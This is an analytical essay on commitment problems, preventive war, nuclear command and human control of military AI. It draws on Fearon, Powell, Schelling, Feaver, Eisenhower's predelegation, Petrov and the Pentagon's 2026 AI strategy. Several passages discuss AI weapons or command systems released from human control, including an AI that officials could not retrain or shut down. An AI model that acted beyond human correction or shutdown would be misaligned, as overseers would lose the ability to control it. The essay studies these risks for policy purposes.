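Two states with similar drones can at least both change their software, but a promise is worth less when one side is about to become much stronger. The rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its new position, and its rival would like to accept. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The rival may therefore launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects to be weaker later.

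In Fearon's account, a weakening state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear invasion. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but the promise would not have been credible because a stronger Russia could have forced Austria to give way. Fearon thinks this reasoning made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

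Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large such a shift in power must be to cause a war. Call the rising state 1 and the declining state 2. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each could expect to secure by fighting now, and M₁′ what state 1 could expect to secure by fighting next year. B is the total value of what they are disputing, counting all future years, and δ is the weight of next year relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down if

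δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side is how much power shifts in a year, and the right side is what the two states together would save by not fighting. When the shift is larger than the saving, state 1 cannot credibly offer its rival enough to make waiting worthwhile.

Suppose a leader in AI and its rival dispute something worth 1 a year for ever, and each year counts for 0.9 of the year before, so its total value, B, is 10. War would destroy a fifth of that value, and the winner would take the rest. The odds are even today, so each state can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10, or 4, from fighting now. Next year the leader's new AI will raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent and its expected gain from fighting to 7.2. The left side, the discounted rise in the leader's expected gain from fighting, is then 0.9 × 7.2 − 4, or 2.48. The right side, the value war would destroy, is 10 − 8, or 2. The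 rival attacks now because the left side is larger.

Calculating from the rival's side gives the same answer. The leader can offer at most everything this year, worth 1, and 0.28 in each later year, because it could take the other 0.72 by force. That adds up to 3.52, less than the 4 the rival would get by fighting now. An equal split for ever would give each state 5, more than either would get from war now. But the rival already knows that next year the leader could get 7.2 by fighting and only 5 by keeping its word.

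The table varies the example. In its last row, the new AI also lets the leader win at no cost.

| Share of value that war destroys now | Leader's chance of winning next year | Rival's total if it attacks now | Most the rival can expect if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 4 | 4.96 |
| 20% | 90% | 4 | 3.52 |
| 50% | 90% | 2.5 | 5.95 |
| 75% | 100%, at no cost | 1.25 | 1 |

The first two rows show the effect of speed. A rise from 50 to 90 per cent in one year leads to war, but the same rise spread evenly over two years would not meet Powell's condition in either year. Automated research could therefore make a preventive attack more likely if it made AI improve much faster, even if the final advantage were no larger.

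The third row gives a reason to doubt that nuclear powers would go to war over AI. When war destroys half of what is at stake, the rival does far better by waiting, because the leader also wants to avoid those losses and will leave the rival a share. This protection is absent in the last row. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes an advantage that would let a state achieve its aims against any adversary from one that would let it do so with negligible losses. With the second kind, the leader has no reason to leave its rival anything, so the rival may attack even if it expects terrible losses. Delaney doubts that artificial superintelligence would easily provide such an advantage, because some of the rival's nuclear weapons would probably survive.

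Others think a smaller advantage would be enough to cause the problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, puts the chance at better than even that a country which built it alone would gain a decisive advantage over all others. Other countries could then no longer punish it for breaking earlier treaties. Delaney finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. If China expected to lose nearly all its power, Delaney guesses there would be about a 60 per cent chance of attacks severe enough to delay American AI by six months. These could be cyberattacks or secret sabotage, which cost much less than the wars in the table but might only delay the outcome.

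A rising state can sometimes make its promises more believable by giving up part of its strength before the shift in power takes place. Fearon notes that European powers used to do something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A country ahead in AI might share its technology or limit its stock of chips. The forum post also suggests better lie detection, so that leaders could prove they mean to honour a treaty. That would help rivals judge a leader's current intentions, but a sincere leader can still have reason to break the treaty next year, or lose office to somebody who never made the promise.

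Surprise attack fits the same condition, since a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first. Powell's formula gives a threshold for when this rules out peace. If war destroys a fifth of the value at stake and both states are very patient, no peaceful division will hold once striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. A secret change to weapons that fire at machine speed might conceivably provide such an advantage. Fearon urges caution about this argument because European leaders in 1914 held extreme views on the benefits of striking first, yet had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

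### Rules that did not survive war

Even a promise that both sides mean to keep may fail once they are fighting. Maritime law before the First World War required a submarine to surface, give warning and bring the crew to safety before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but found that a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. The naval powers still restated the rule in a 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol, which Germany joined. But obeying the rule was as impractical as before, and it failed again in the Second World War. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) judges that states held back only until war revealed the practical difficulties.

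The limits on bombing cities broke down for a different reason, an accident that led to retaliation. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities, and for a while they did. Lamberth and Scharre attribute Hitler's restraint to fear that Britain would retaliate in kind. That fits Germany's bombing of Warsaw and Rotterdam, since Poland and the Netherlands could not bomb Berlin in return. Then, in August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

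A pledge of human control could fail in both ways. Human approval requires a working link to the weapon, and an enemy can jam that link. A drone that waits for permission may then lose its target or get shot down, so obeying the pledge becomes dangerous when the fighting is hardest, as surfacing did for submarines. Accidents could also start a chain of reprisals. If a drone under human control malfunctioned and hit a bus, the enemy could not tell from the wreck whether the cause was a person's decision, a fault or a weapon released from human control.

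A narrowly worded promise is also hard to believe, because a state can follow the wording and still defeat its purpose. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only in projectiles, and at Ypres in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters. An army could likewise satisfy a rule requiring human approval by having an officer click through hundreds of targets an hour.

Some restraints have lasted better. Most states have kept to the ban on chemical weapons, although even the threat of gas is useful because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks. CNAS credits the simplicity of a "no gas" rule, the suffering that gas causes, and the fear of retaliation in kind. Complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon under some conditions. A pledge of human control is a conditional rule, because it allows a drone to fly and fire if a person has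 approved the target. The two world wars were unusually severe tests, though, and states might keep a pledge in a border clash that they would break in a fight for national survival.

### Threats that nobody can call off

States may also release control on purpose, to make a threat believable. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a country threatens to answer a nuclear attack with its own missiles. After the attack, retaliation will not bring back the dead, and the surviving leaders may prefer to save what is left. An attacker who expects this may not believe the threat. The country can therefore gain by giving up the choice in advance, as an army that burns the bridge behind it convinces the enemy that it will not retreat.

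Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a computer connected to a device that would destroy all human life if the enemy committed any of several forbidden acts. Such a threat would be frightening and almost certain to take effect. Kahn still rejected the machine, because a fault or a misjudgement would kill everyone and nobody could intervene. He later wrote of two drivers racing towards each other, one of whom throws his steering wheel out of the window. This forces the other driver to swerve, but only if he sees it happen. If both throw away their wheels, they crash.

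Automatic retaliation may add less to deterrence than it seems to. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 if its victim did nothing and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. It should hold back if it thinks retaliation is more than about 9 per cent likely. If the victim's officers would probably retaliate, the likelihood is already well above that figure, so making retaliation certain would not change the attacker's decision. An automatic system makes a difference only if the attacker thinks it can kill the leaders or cut them off before they give an order. The system could also fire by mistake. If the chance of that were 1 per cent each year, the chance of it happening within 30 years would be 26 per cent.

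The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case its leaders were dead or cut off. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders could activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the leadership had failed, the decision passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), a magazine article republished by Kritik Bakış, instead describes Perimeter as able to launch missiles automatically, and quotes Robert Work, the former US deputy defence secretary, as believing that it is operational. If Hoffman is right, Perimeter kept a human in the loop and made retaliation more likely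 but not certain.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and the Western public first heard of it in 1993. A retaliatory system cannot deter a rival that does not know about it, though it may still kill millions after an attack. Perimeter may instead have been meant to calm Soviet leaders. If they were sure that somebody would retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to launch at the first uncertain warning.

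A government may announce such a device and declare that nobody can call its missiles back, but a rival cannot see the software and has reason to suspect a bluff. This reverses the problem of the hidden switch, because the state is now trying to prove that no person is in control. But the rival does not have to be sure, since any chance of retaliation above 9 per cent was enough in the example above.

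Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffen have proposed a "dead hand" for the United States. Lowther told Kritik Bakış that a president might have only five minutes to decide, with little knowledge of nuclear strategy. Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to possible attacks, and the system would carry out those decisions if it lost contact. This would release the system from human control over one order, but only partly, since a president could change the instructions in peacetime. Most American defence experts oppose giving AI any such role. Contact can fail without an attack, as the Gettysburg's data link did, so the system would need other evidence that a war had begun.

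Release could also make a promise believable. Delaney suggests that the United States could build an AI that refused to help overthrow foreign governments and blocked any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. The promise would bind the government only if its own officials could not retrain the AI, so to that extent they would have to release it fully. China would still have to confirm that the AI really had this rule. Delaney expects that the United States might be unwilling to accept such a strict limit.

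### Reputation and repeated dealings

States keep many promises that no court could enforce, because they deal with each other for decades and a state that cheats today can expect retaliation and less cooperation later. The United States and the Soviet Union made arms treaties in the 1970s that relied on each side's own intelligence to catch cheating. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that states complied mainly because their enemies did, that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other, and that "unilateral restraint is rare". His findings support the view that repeated dealings can sustain a promise, but more through fear of retaliation than concern for reputation.

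That fear deters cheating only if the other side would discover it soon enough. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint was worthwhile as long as each round mattered at least a third as much as the one before, assuming the rival would notice a breach after one round. If discovery takes five rounds, each round must matter at least about 80 per cent as much as the one before, and if it takes ten, about 90 per cent. Evidence from wreckage or suspiciously fast reactions comes too late to prevent a breach, but it can still make a promise easier to believe by shortening the delay.

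Because software is easy to change, a rival that discovers the cheating can remove human approval from its own drones just as quickly, so the cheat's head start may be brief. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reaches a similar conclusion about chips that report on a drone's behaviour. Either side could stop the reporting at any moment, but the arrangement could still be stable if both wanted it and each could do the same if the other stopped.

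For a promise to be believable, the victim must also be able to retaliate after the first breach. An army that loses some vehicles to released drones can retaliate the next day, but a gunslinger shot in the back cannot, and Fearon points out that no number of future meetings would make his rival's promise safe. A state that expected superintelligence to leave its rivals helpless could likewise expect to break its promise without facing retaliation.

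A bad reputation does a state less harm when its partners have few alternatives. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which large-scale cooperation can emerge when players favour partners with good reputations. Those models describe whole populations, where players can replace a cheat with a more honest partner, but neither the United States nor China can find a substitute for the other in an agreement on military AI.

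Morrow's study did find one restraint that depends less on the enemy. Domestic institutions in democracies sometimes make a government more likely to keep obeying a treaty after its opponent has broken it.

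## The view that states will keep control in their own interest

Some officers and analysts think states often prefer to keep people in charge of their military AI, whatever their rivals do, because a weapon that nobody controls may hurt its owner before it hurts the enemy. A state with this preference needs no promise to stop it from giving up control.

### Weapons that an army can trust

Paul Scharre thinks competition in speed could push people out of the loop, but he also writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that armed forces want weapons they can trust and effective control over their own troops. They often accept equipment that is heavier or harder to use than a commercial version because it is tougher. They could not trust an AI weapon that occasionally attacked its own side. Besides causing casualties, it would force every friendly unit nearby to keep clear of it.

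People make such mistakes too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos thinks an AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented this, but he opposes letting it make the decision. He writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little ambiguity. In a city street, a figure at a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot, and a soldier has to judge which.

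The story doesn't show that people judge better than machines, since a person with excellent information made the error. Ramos's argument also depends on his claim that more data and computing power will not give machines this kind of judgement. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among those who treat the gap as temporary. If Schmidt is right, unreliability is a reason for human control only until the machines improve. It may already no longer be a reason for human control of interceptors such as Ukraine's Octopus, which hunt drones in the sky.

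A mistaken attack can also start a war or widen one. Scharre points out that if forces fight faster than political leaders can decide, the leaders may be unable to limit or end the fighting. So a government that wants to win a border dispute and then stop has a selfish reason to keep its weapons responsive to orders, even if the enemy's weapons are quicker.

But armed forces tolerate many accidents. Scharre counts more than 5,000 American servicemembers who died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in service. The Pentagon put the F-35 fighter into production before its first test flight. Because armed forces want trustworthy weapons, they would probably reject a drone that attacked its own side every week, but they might accept one that won battles and attacked its own side once a year.

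### Who answers for a mistake

Ramos told his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. An army can retrain, demote or prosecute an officer in that position, and other officers learn from it. Since commanders answer for what their forces do, they have reason to refuse a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict.

Accountability gives commanders a reason to keep human control only if superiors and courts refuse to let them blame the machine. After the Gettysburg fired on American jets, investigators could fault a captain who had ordered the shots. If software had chosen to fire, he could have blamed the programmers, and they could have blamed the officials who approved the system. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* warns that responsibility becomes harder to assign when a weapon has substantial autonomy and the state requires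 only what China calls "appropriate" human involvement. A commander who could escape blame by blaming the machine might even prefer to release it.

### Rulers who want the last word

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that states will keep control of military AI mainly because their leaders want to keep power. According to the commentary, no political leader would give the most important decision of a lifetime to a machine, and authoritarian leaders are the least willing to delegate such decisions to anyone. An authoritarian ruler also has to worry that an armed force able to defeat a foreign enemy could overthrow him.

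China has written this concentration of power into its institutions. Under the Chairman Responsibility System, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, can order a nuclear launch. Xi Jinping holds that post and also leads the Communist Party. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Chairman responsibility system*, the chairman also decides whether to enter a war, deploy troops or bring strategic weapons into service. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of the country's most senior generals. According to Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, they were accused of "seriously trampling on" the system. The accusation doesn't specify what they did, but it shows how seriously the leadership takes challenges to the chairman's authority.

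This control slows the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Some PLA researchers favour mission command, in which senior officers let those below them make more of the decisions, because they think future wars will otherwise overwhelm commanders with data. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…*, expect the PLA to adopt the idea unevenly and incompletely, because it conflicts with the Party's preference for centralised command. They predict slower and less flexible decisions if the Party keeps command centralised. This is good evidence that a government will accept a military disadvantage to keep political control, at least in peacetime.

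That evidence concerns delegation to officers, however, and a ruler might trust a machine more than an officer. A machine has no friends in the high command and, unless its design is badly flawed, no ambitions of its own. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders could turn to AI command systems to get round potential disloyalty, though PLA researchers consider such systems a distant prospect. The political scientist Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, attributes both the purges of generals and the enthusiasm for AI to the same distrust. Only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission are still filled, one of them by Xi.

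Such a ruler would remove the officers between himself and the weapons without giving up his own control, and he might feel more in charge than before. But one person cannot watch thousands of decisions, so an AI that planned and started operations in his name would have little effective supervision. Lim adds that frightened officers exaggerate how ready their units are, and that an AI using their reports would repeat the exaggeration. Systems that rely mainly on sensors have less of this problem.

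A ruler who fears disloyal forces therefore has a strong reason to refuse full release, since an AI that nobody could correct or shut down would be the kind of force he fears. That fear gives him a much weaker reason to refuse release of command, and may even motivate him to release it.

### What Chinese military writers say

Official Chinese statements firmly support human control of military AI. An article in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, on New Year's Eve 2024 insisted that AI should enhance human decision-makers and never replace them, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Another article in the paper warned that humanoid combat robots could cause "indiscriminate killings", according to Dang's *China’s military mouthpiece warns of ‘moral pitfalls’ of humanoid fighters*.

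Lim measured how often such assurances appear by searching more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles for set phrases. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of the increase came from wider coverage of AI, since articles mentioning it rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of these that included the assurance rose from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent.

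PLA Daily's usual reason for keeping humans in control is that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war. Lim found that arguments about operations outnumbered arguments about Party control by more than 20 to one, so in print the army relies on accountability far more than on the regime's security. He cautions that the two overlap, and that praise for human commanders also protects the standing of the officer corps. Because the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission and prints nothing without authorisation, it is good evidence of the military's official position, but not of what officers believe or what engineers build.

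Specialist journals go into more detail about what could go wrong. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. Officers or researchers affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of them, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Some writers feared that people might not be able to fully control AI systems, and that losing control could escalate a conflict. Others worried about attacks on friendly forces, or that unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so its engineers also lack combat data for training the systems.

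These authors were writing for other Chinese specialists, so they were less likely to be trying to reassure foreigners. But many had no access to secret programmes, and censorship may have shaped what they published. They also wanted China to build the weapons despite the risks. Some recommended more autonomy because jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator and radio works poorly under water. According to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), even PLA Daily has said that technology is moving armed forces towards human-on-the-loop command. An officer could believe in the commander's final authority and still accept a system that fires unless somebody stops it.

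### Always and never

Nuclear weapons are the longest-running example of governments choosing between control and readiness. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the central problem the always/never dilemma. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give the order, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authorization. Measures that help with one aim often harm the other.

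Suppose a launch depends on two officers in separate bunkers. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being dead or out of contact when a valid order arrives, and a one-in-1,000 chance of launching without an order. (The numbers are invented, and the calculations treat the officers' failures as independent.) If both officers must act, the chance of an unauthorised launch is one in a million, but a valid order fails 19 per cent of the time. If either can act alone, a valid order fails 1 per cent of the time, but the chance of an unauthorised launch rises to about one in 500.

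Better communications would improve both figures, but in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers think a network that could survive every possible attack would be far too expensive. They add civilian control as a third aim, because governments want much tighter political supervision of nuclear weapons than of ordinary ones.

The United States tightened its control of nuclear weapons in the 1960s by fitting them with permissive action links, locks that prevent use without a code. President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962) ordered them for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by US forces. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) lists enemy states, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies among those the locks were meant to stop, and says that allies were the original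 concern. Documents at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, also mention fear of "a psychotic attempt to fire one". The US military chiefs objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Kennedy overruled them during the Cold War, so rivalry between states did not always prevent tighter control.

### Eisenhower's instructions

Kennedy's predecessor, President Eisenhower, had loosened control for fear of a surprise attack. In the mid-1950s he gave commanders advance permission, known as predelegation, to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory, and he soon extended it. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reproduces instructions that let commanders respond with nuclear weapons to a nuclear attack on the United States or a major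 assault on large US forces abroad, if there was no time or no way to reach the president. The instructions did not clearly require that an assault abroad be nuclear, so if Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery alone, the US commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons.

The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that Eisenhower delegated this approval mainly in case a first strike cut off the president, and that Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept his instructions in force. Eisenhower therefore gave away the most important decision of his life, which AI Frontiers considers almost unthinkable for an elected leader, though he gave it to generals and not to a machine.

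Eisenhower worked hard to limit the authority he had delegated. He revised drafts to prevent commanders from assuming it "through accident or misinformation", and thought that extending it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or his successor.

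The limits were hard to keep. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day, so he regularly held the authority in peacetime. He passed it on to the commanders below him, who often lost contact with his headquarters in Hawaii. General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

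Predelegation and coded locks work against each other. As Feaver and Geers explain, a commander who is to act when the president is dead must already have everything he needs to issue a valid order. That also lets him make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. A lock still stops a rogue sergeant or an ally who seizes a warhead, but it cannot stop a general who has the code.

Later governments took back some of this authority. In 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changes to a plan that called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. They wanted commanders to be able to respond against only one country, and to answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. In 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke at least part of the authority it had delegated in the 1950s.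 The public does not know whether any of that authority remains.

### The officer who doubted the alarm

The Soviet Union kept people between its warning sensors and its missiles. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. The system reported one incoming American missile, and then four more. Petrov could not launch anything himself, but he had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real.

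Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm, as David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand*. He did not think the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted a warning system he knew was new and faulty. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. He later admitted that he had been far from certain.

In this case, the Soviet Union kept a person in control at a time when its leaders feared a surprise attack. The case also shows that a person can doubt the whole situation in a way the designers had not programmed in. An engineer could have written a rule against believing in a five-missile attack, but only after thinking of that scenario.

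Petrov may not have prevented a war, though, since his superiors would still have had to decide on a response, and ground radars could have contradicted the satellites a few minutes later. A state also cannot count on having someone like him on duty. People in a similar position aboard the Gettysburg believed their displays. With Perimeter, the Soviet government loosened its leaders' control because it feared a first strike, but it did not hand the decision to a machine.

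### Whether restraint at the top spreads downwards

Most uses of military AI are much more frequent and much less momentous than a nuclear launch. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, AI Frontiers reports. Nuclear planners choose large targets long in advance and do not expect to repeat the process every few minutes, so they gain little from automation, which makes restraint easier. AI Frontiers argues that Presidents Biden and Xi readily agreed in 2024 to keep AI away from launch decisions because neither would have considered the alternative.

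A state could therefore keep people in charge of its nuclear missiles while releasing its drones from human control. Larry Wortzel, an analyst of the Chinese military, sees this division in its writings, which he says combine nuclear restraint with an "aggressive push" towards autonomous systems at lower levels, according to The Washington Times (2025). He fears that in a crisis a rival might not know which Chinese actions a person had ordered.

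Eisenhower's instructions partly support this expectation, since air defence came first. Feaver and Geers consider the case for predelegation much stronger for air defence, because a defensive weapon has only a short time to work and a mistaken shot would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, with less risk of provoking the Soviet Union. They think defending computer networks will require some automation, because an attack can do its damage before an officer has looked at the evidence. But somebody must establish who the attacker was before striking back, so a fast threat is a reason to release a defence but doesn't make it safe to release a counterattack.

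But within a few years delegation had spread from air defence to the commander of the strategic bombers, whose use of nuclear weapons would be neither frequent nor local. Fear that the president would be dead or unreachable drove this change more than the number of decisions did, and that fear can persist even if launches are rare. New weapons may add to it. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and consider a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut this to less than ten.

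At lower levels of command, jamming often puts drone operators in Admiral Felt's position, and they too can give permission in advance. If the precedent is a guide, states will first release weapons from human control where communications are worst, which includes much of the sea. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia has shown it is willing to deploy Poseidon, an autonomous underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. That willingness is a counterexample to the idea that states show restraint at the highest level, and to the idea that authoritarian rulers are always the least willing to delegate.

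Eisenhower gave up some of his control through predelegation, but people still made the decision. His generals could refuse to fire, just as Petrov could doubt the warning on his screen. A released weapon has no officer to reconsider the instructions when the situation differs from the one its designers expected. Predelegation is therefore a closer precedent for trusting subordinates than for trusting machines. It is no precedent for full release, because the president could take his authority back once he regained contact.

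Restraint in peacetime may also be a poor guide to what a government will do when it fears for its survival. In a study for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), the political scientist Vipin Narang notes that some states may change who can use their nuclear weapons as a crisis develops, because their forces must not fail when they need them most. North Korea announced a policy of this kind in 2022, according to the Modern War Institute, saying it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. The announcement may be a bluff, and "automatically" could mean that officers would follow standing orders. But Kim Jong Un, who has as much reason as any ruler to fear losing control of his weapons, evidently wants his enemies to think that killing him would not prevent their use.

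## The view that delegating to machines is an advantage to be taken

Many officers and officials see delegation as an advantage to be taken, not as something a rival forces on them. They expect an army that lets machines make some decisions, within limits that people set, to lose fewer soldiers and win more often. They argue that waiting for a person to decide also leads to deaths, that rivals will not wait, and that a commander who hands a decision to a machine is still responsible for the result.

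Suppose explosive boats are attacking a warship. The captain sets the guns to fire, for the next 20 minutes, at any fast boat that heads straight for the ship from within three kilometres. This releases a weapon, because software now picks each target, but the captain has decided what the guns may attack, where and for how long. A captain who gave the same order in a crowded fishing harbour would be to blame for any fishermen killed. Supporters of delegation would say that the captain still exercises judgement, but does so before the software picks its targets.

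They also expect civilians to benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper's claim that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians. That is a good reason to automate aiming, but having a person approve the target doesn't make a missile less accurate. Releasing the weapon from human control is the only option that helps when nobody can approve a shot in time or when jamming has cut the link.

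The claim about responsibility is easier to defend as law than as a safeguard. A court can hold an officer responsible for a minefield without proof that he knew who would step on it, so a commander can remain responsible for a weapon he no longer controls. But punishment comes after the strike, and the threat of it makes officers more careful only if they can foresee what the weapon will do.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

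The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, contrary to many news reports.

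The US government deliberately chose the flexible word "appropriate". It explained in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgement could differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service describes this judgement as broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it, so the captain's order to the guns would probably qualify.

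The directive is stricter about engineering. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or request an operator's input. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive also applies the Pentagon's AI principles, which call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Together, these requirements rule out releasing a weapon entirely from human control.

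Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Many weapons are exempt from this review. A supervised system is exempt if it defends a base, a crewed ship or a deployed drone by attacking objects and not people. So is a "semi-autonomous" weapon, which attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Russian drone that struck the gas station in Zaporizhzhia might count as semi-autonomous if its operators selected the station and the software chose only where to hit it.

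The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but Congress now requires notice of any waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The directive applies only to weapons, which is the bigger gap when it comes to handing command to machines. It does not cover cyber operations or planning software that is not itself a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the Pentagon treat the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Until the Pentagon does, an AI could direct much of an operation without triggering the senior review, provided that each weapon it used had a human operator.

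### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War (2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI's behaviour matches what people intend.

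Hegseth stated the comparison as a general rule, but the answer depends on the system. He is probably right about some systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drone defence would save 20 soldiers a month, and that another six months of testing has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fatal flaw. 120 soldiers would die because of the delay, so testing would save lives on balance only if the flaw would have killed more than 1,200 people. A fault in a short-range interceptor is unlikely to kill that many, but a fault in an AI that plans attacks on a nuclear-armed state could kill far more.

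The strategy covers both kinds. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth described the project as decision support, so it is not release of command, but it would build much of the software that release of command requires.

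Hegseth also wanted suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a weapon's software changes in ways that could affect its behaviour, so a weapon built around such a model might need retesting every few months. Hegseth named testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He did not mention the directive, but it is departmental policy rather than statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it.

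The Pentagon was adding AI projects but had few staff to check them and raise objections. The Government Accountability Office's October survey of ten AI projects found that officials on six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Officials on four said their requirements did not follow the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI, which were never binding. KJZZ reported that the division that teaches those tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

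### A doctrine for machines that act first

In April 2026 the US military approved a new edition of its doctrine on targeting, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report in June. The doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions", and describes an expected change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If those actions include starting operations, the change would be a release of command.

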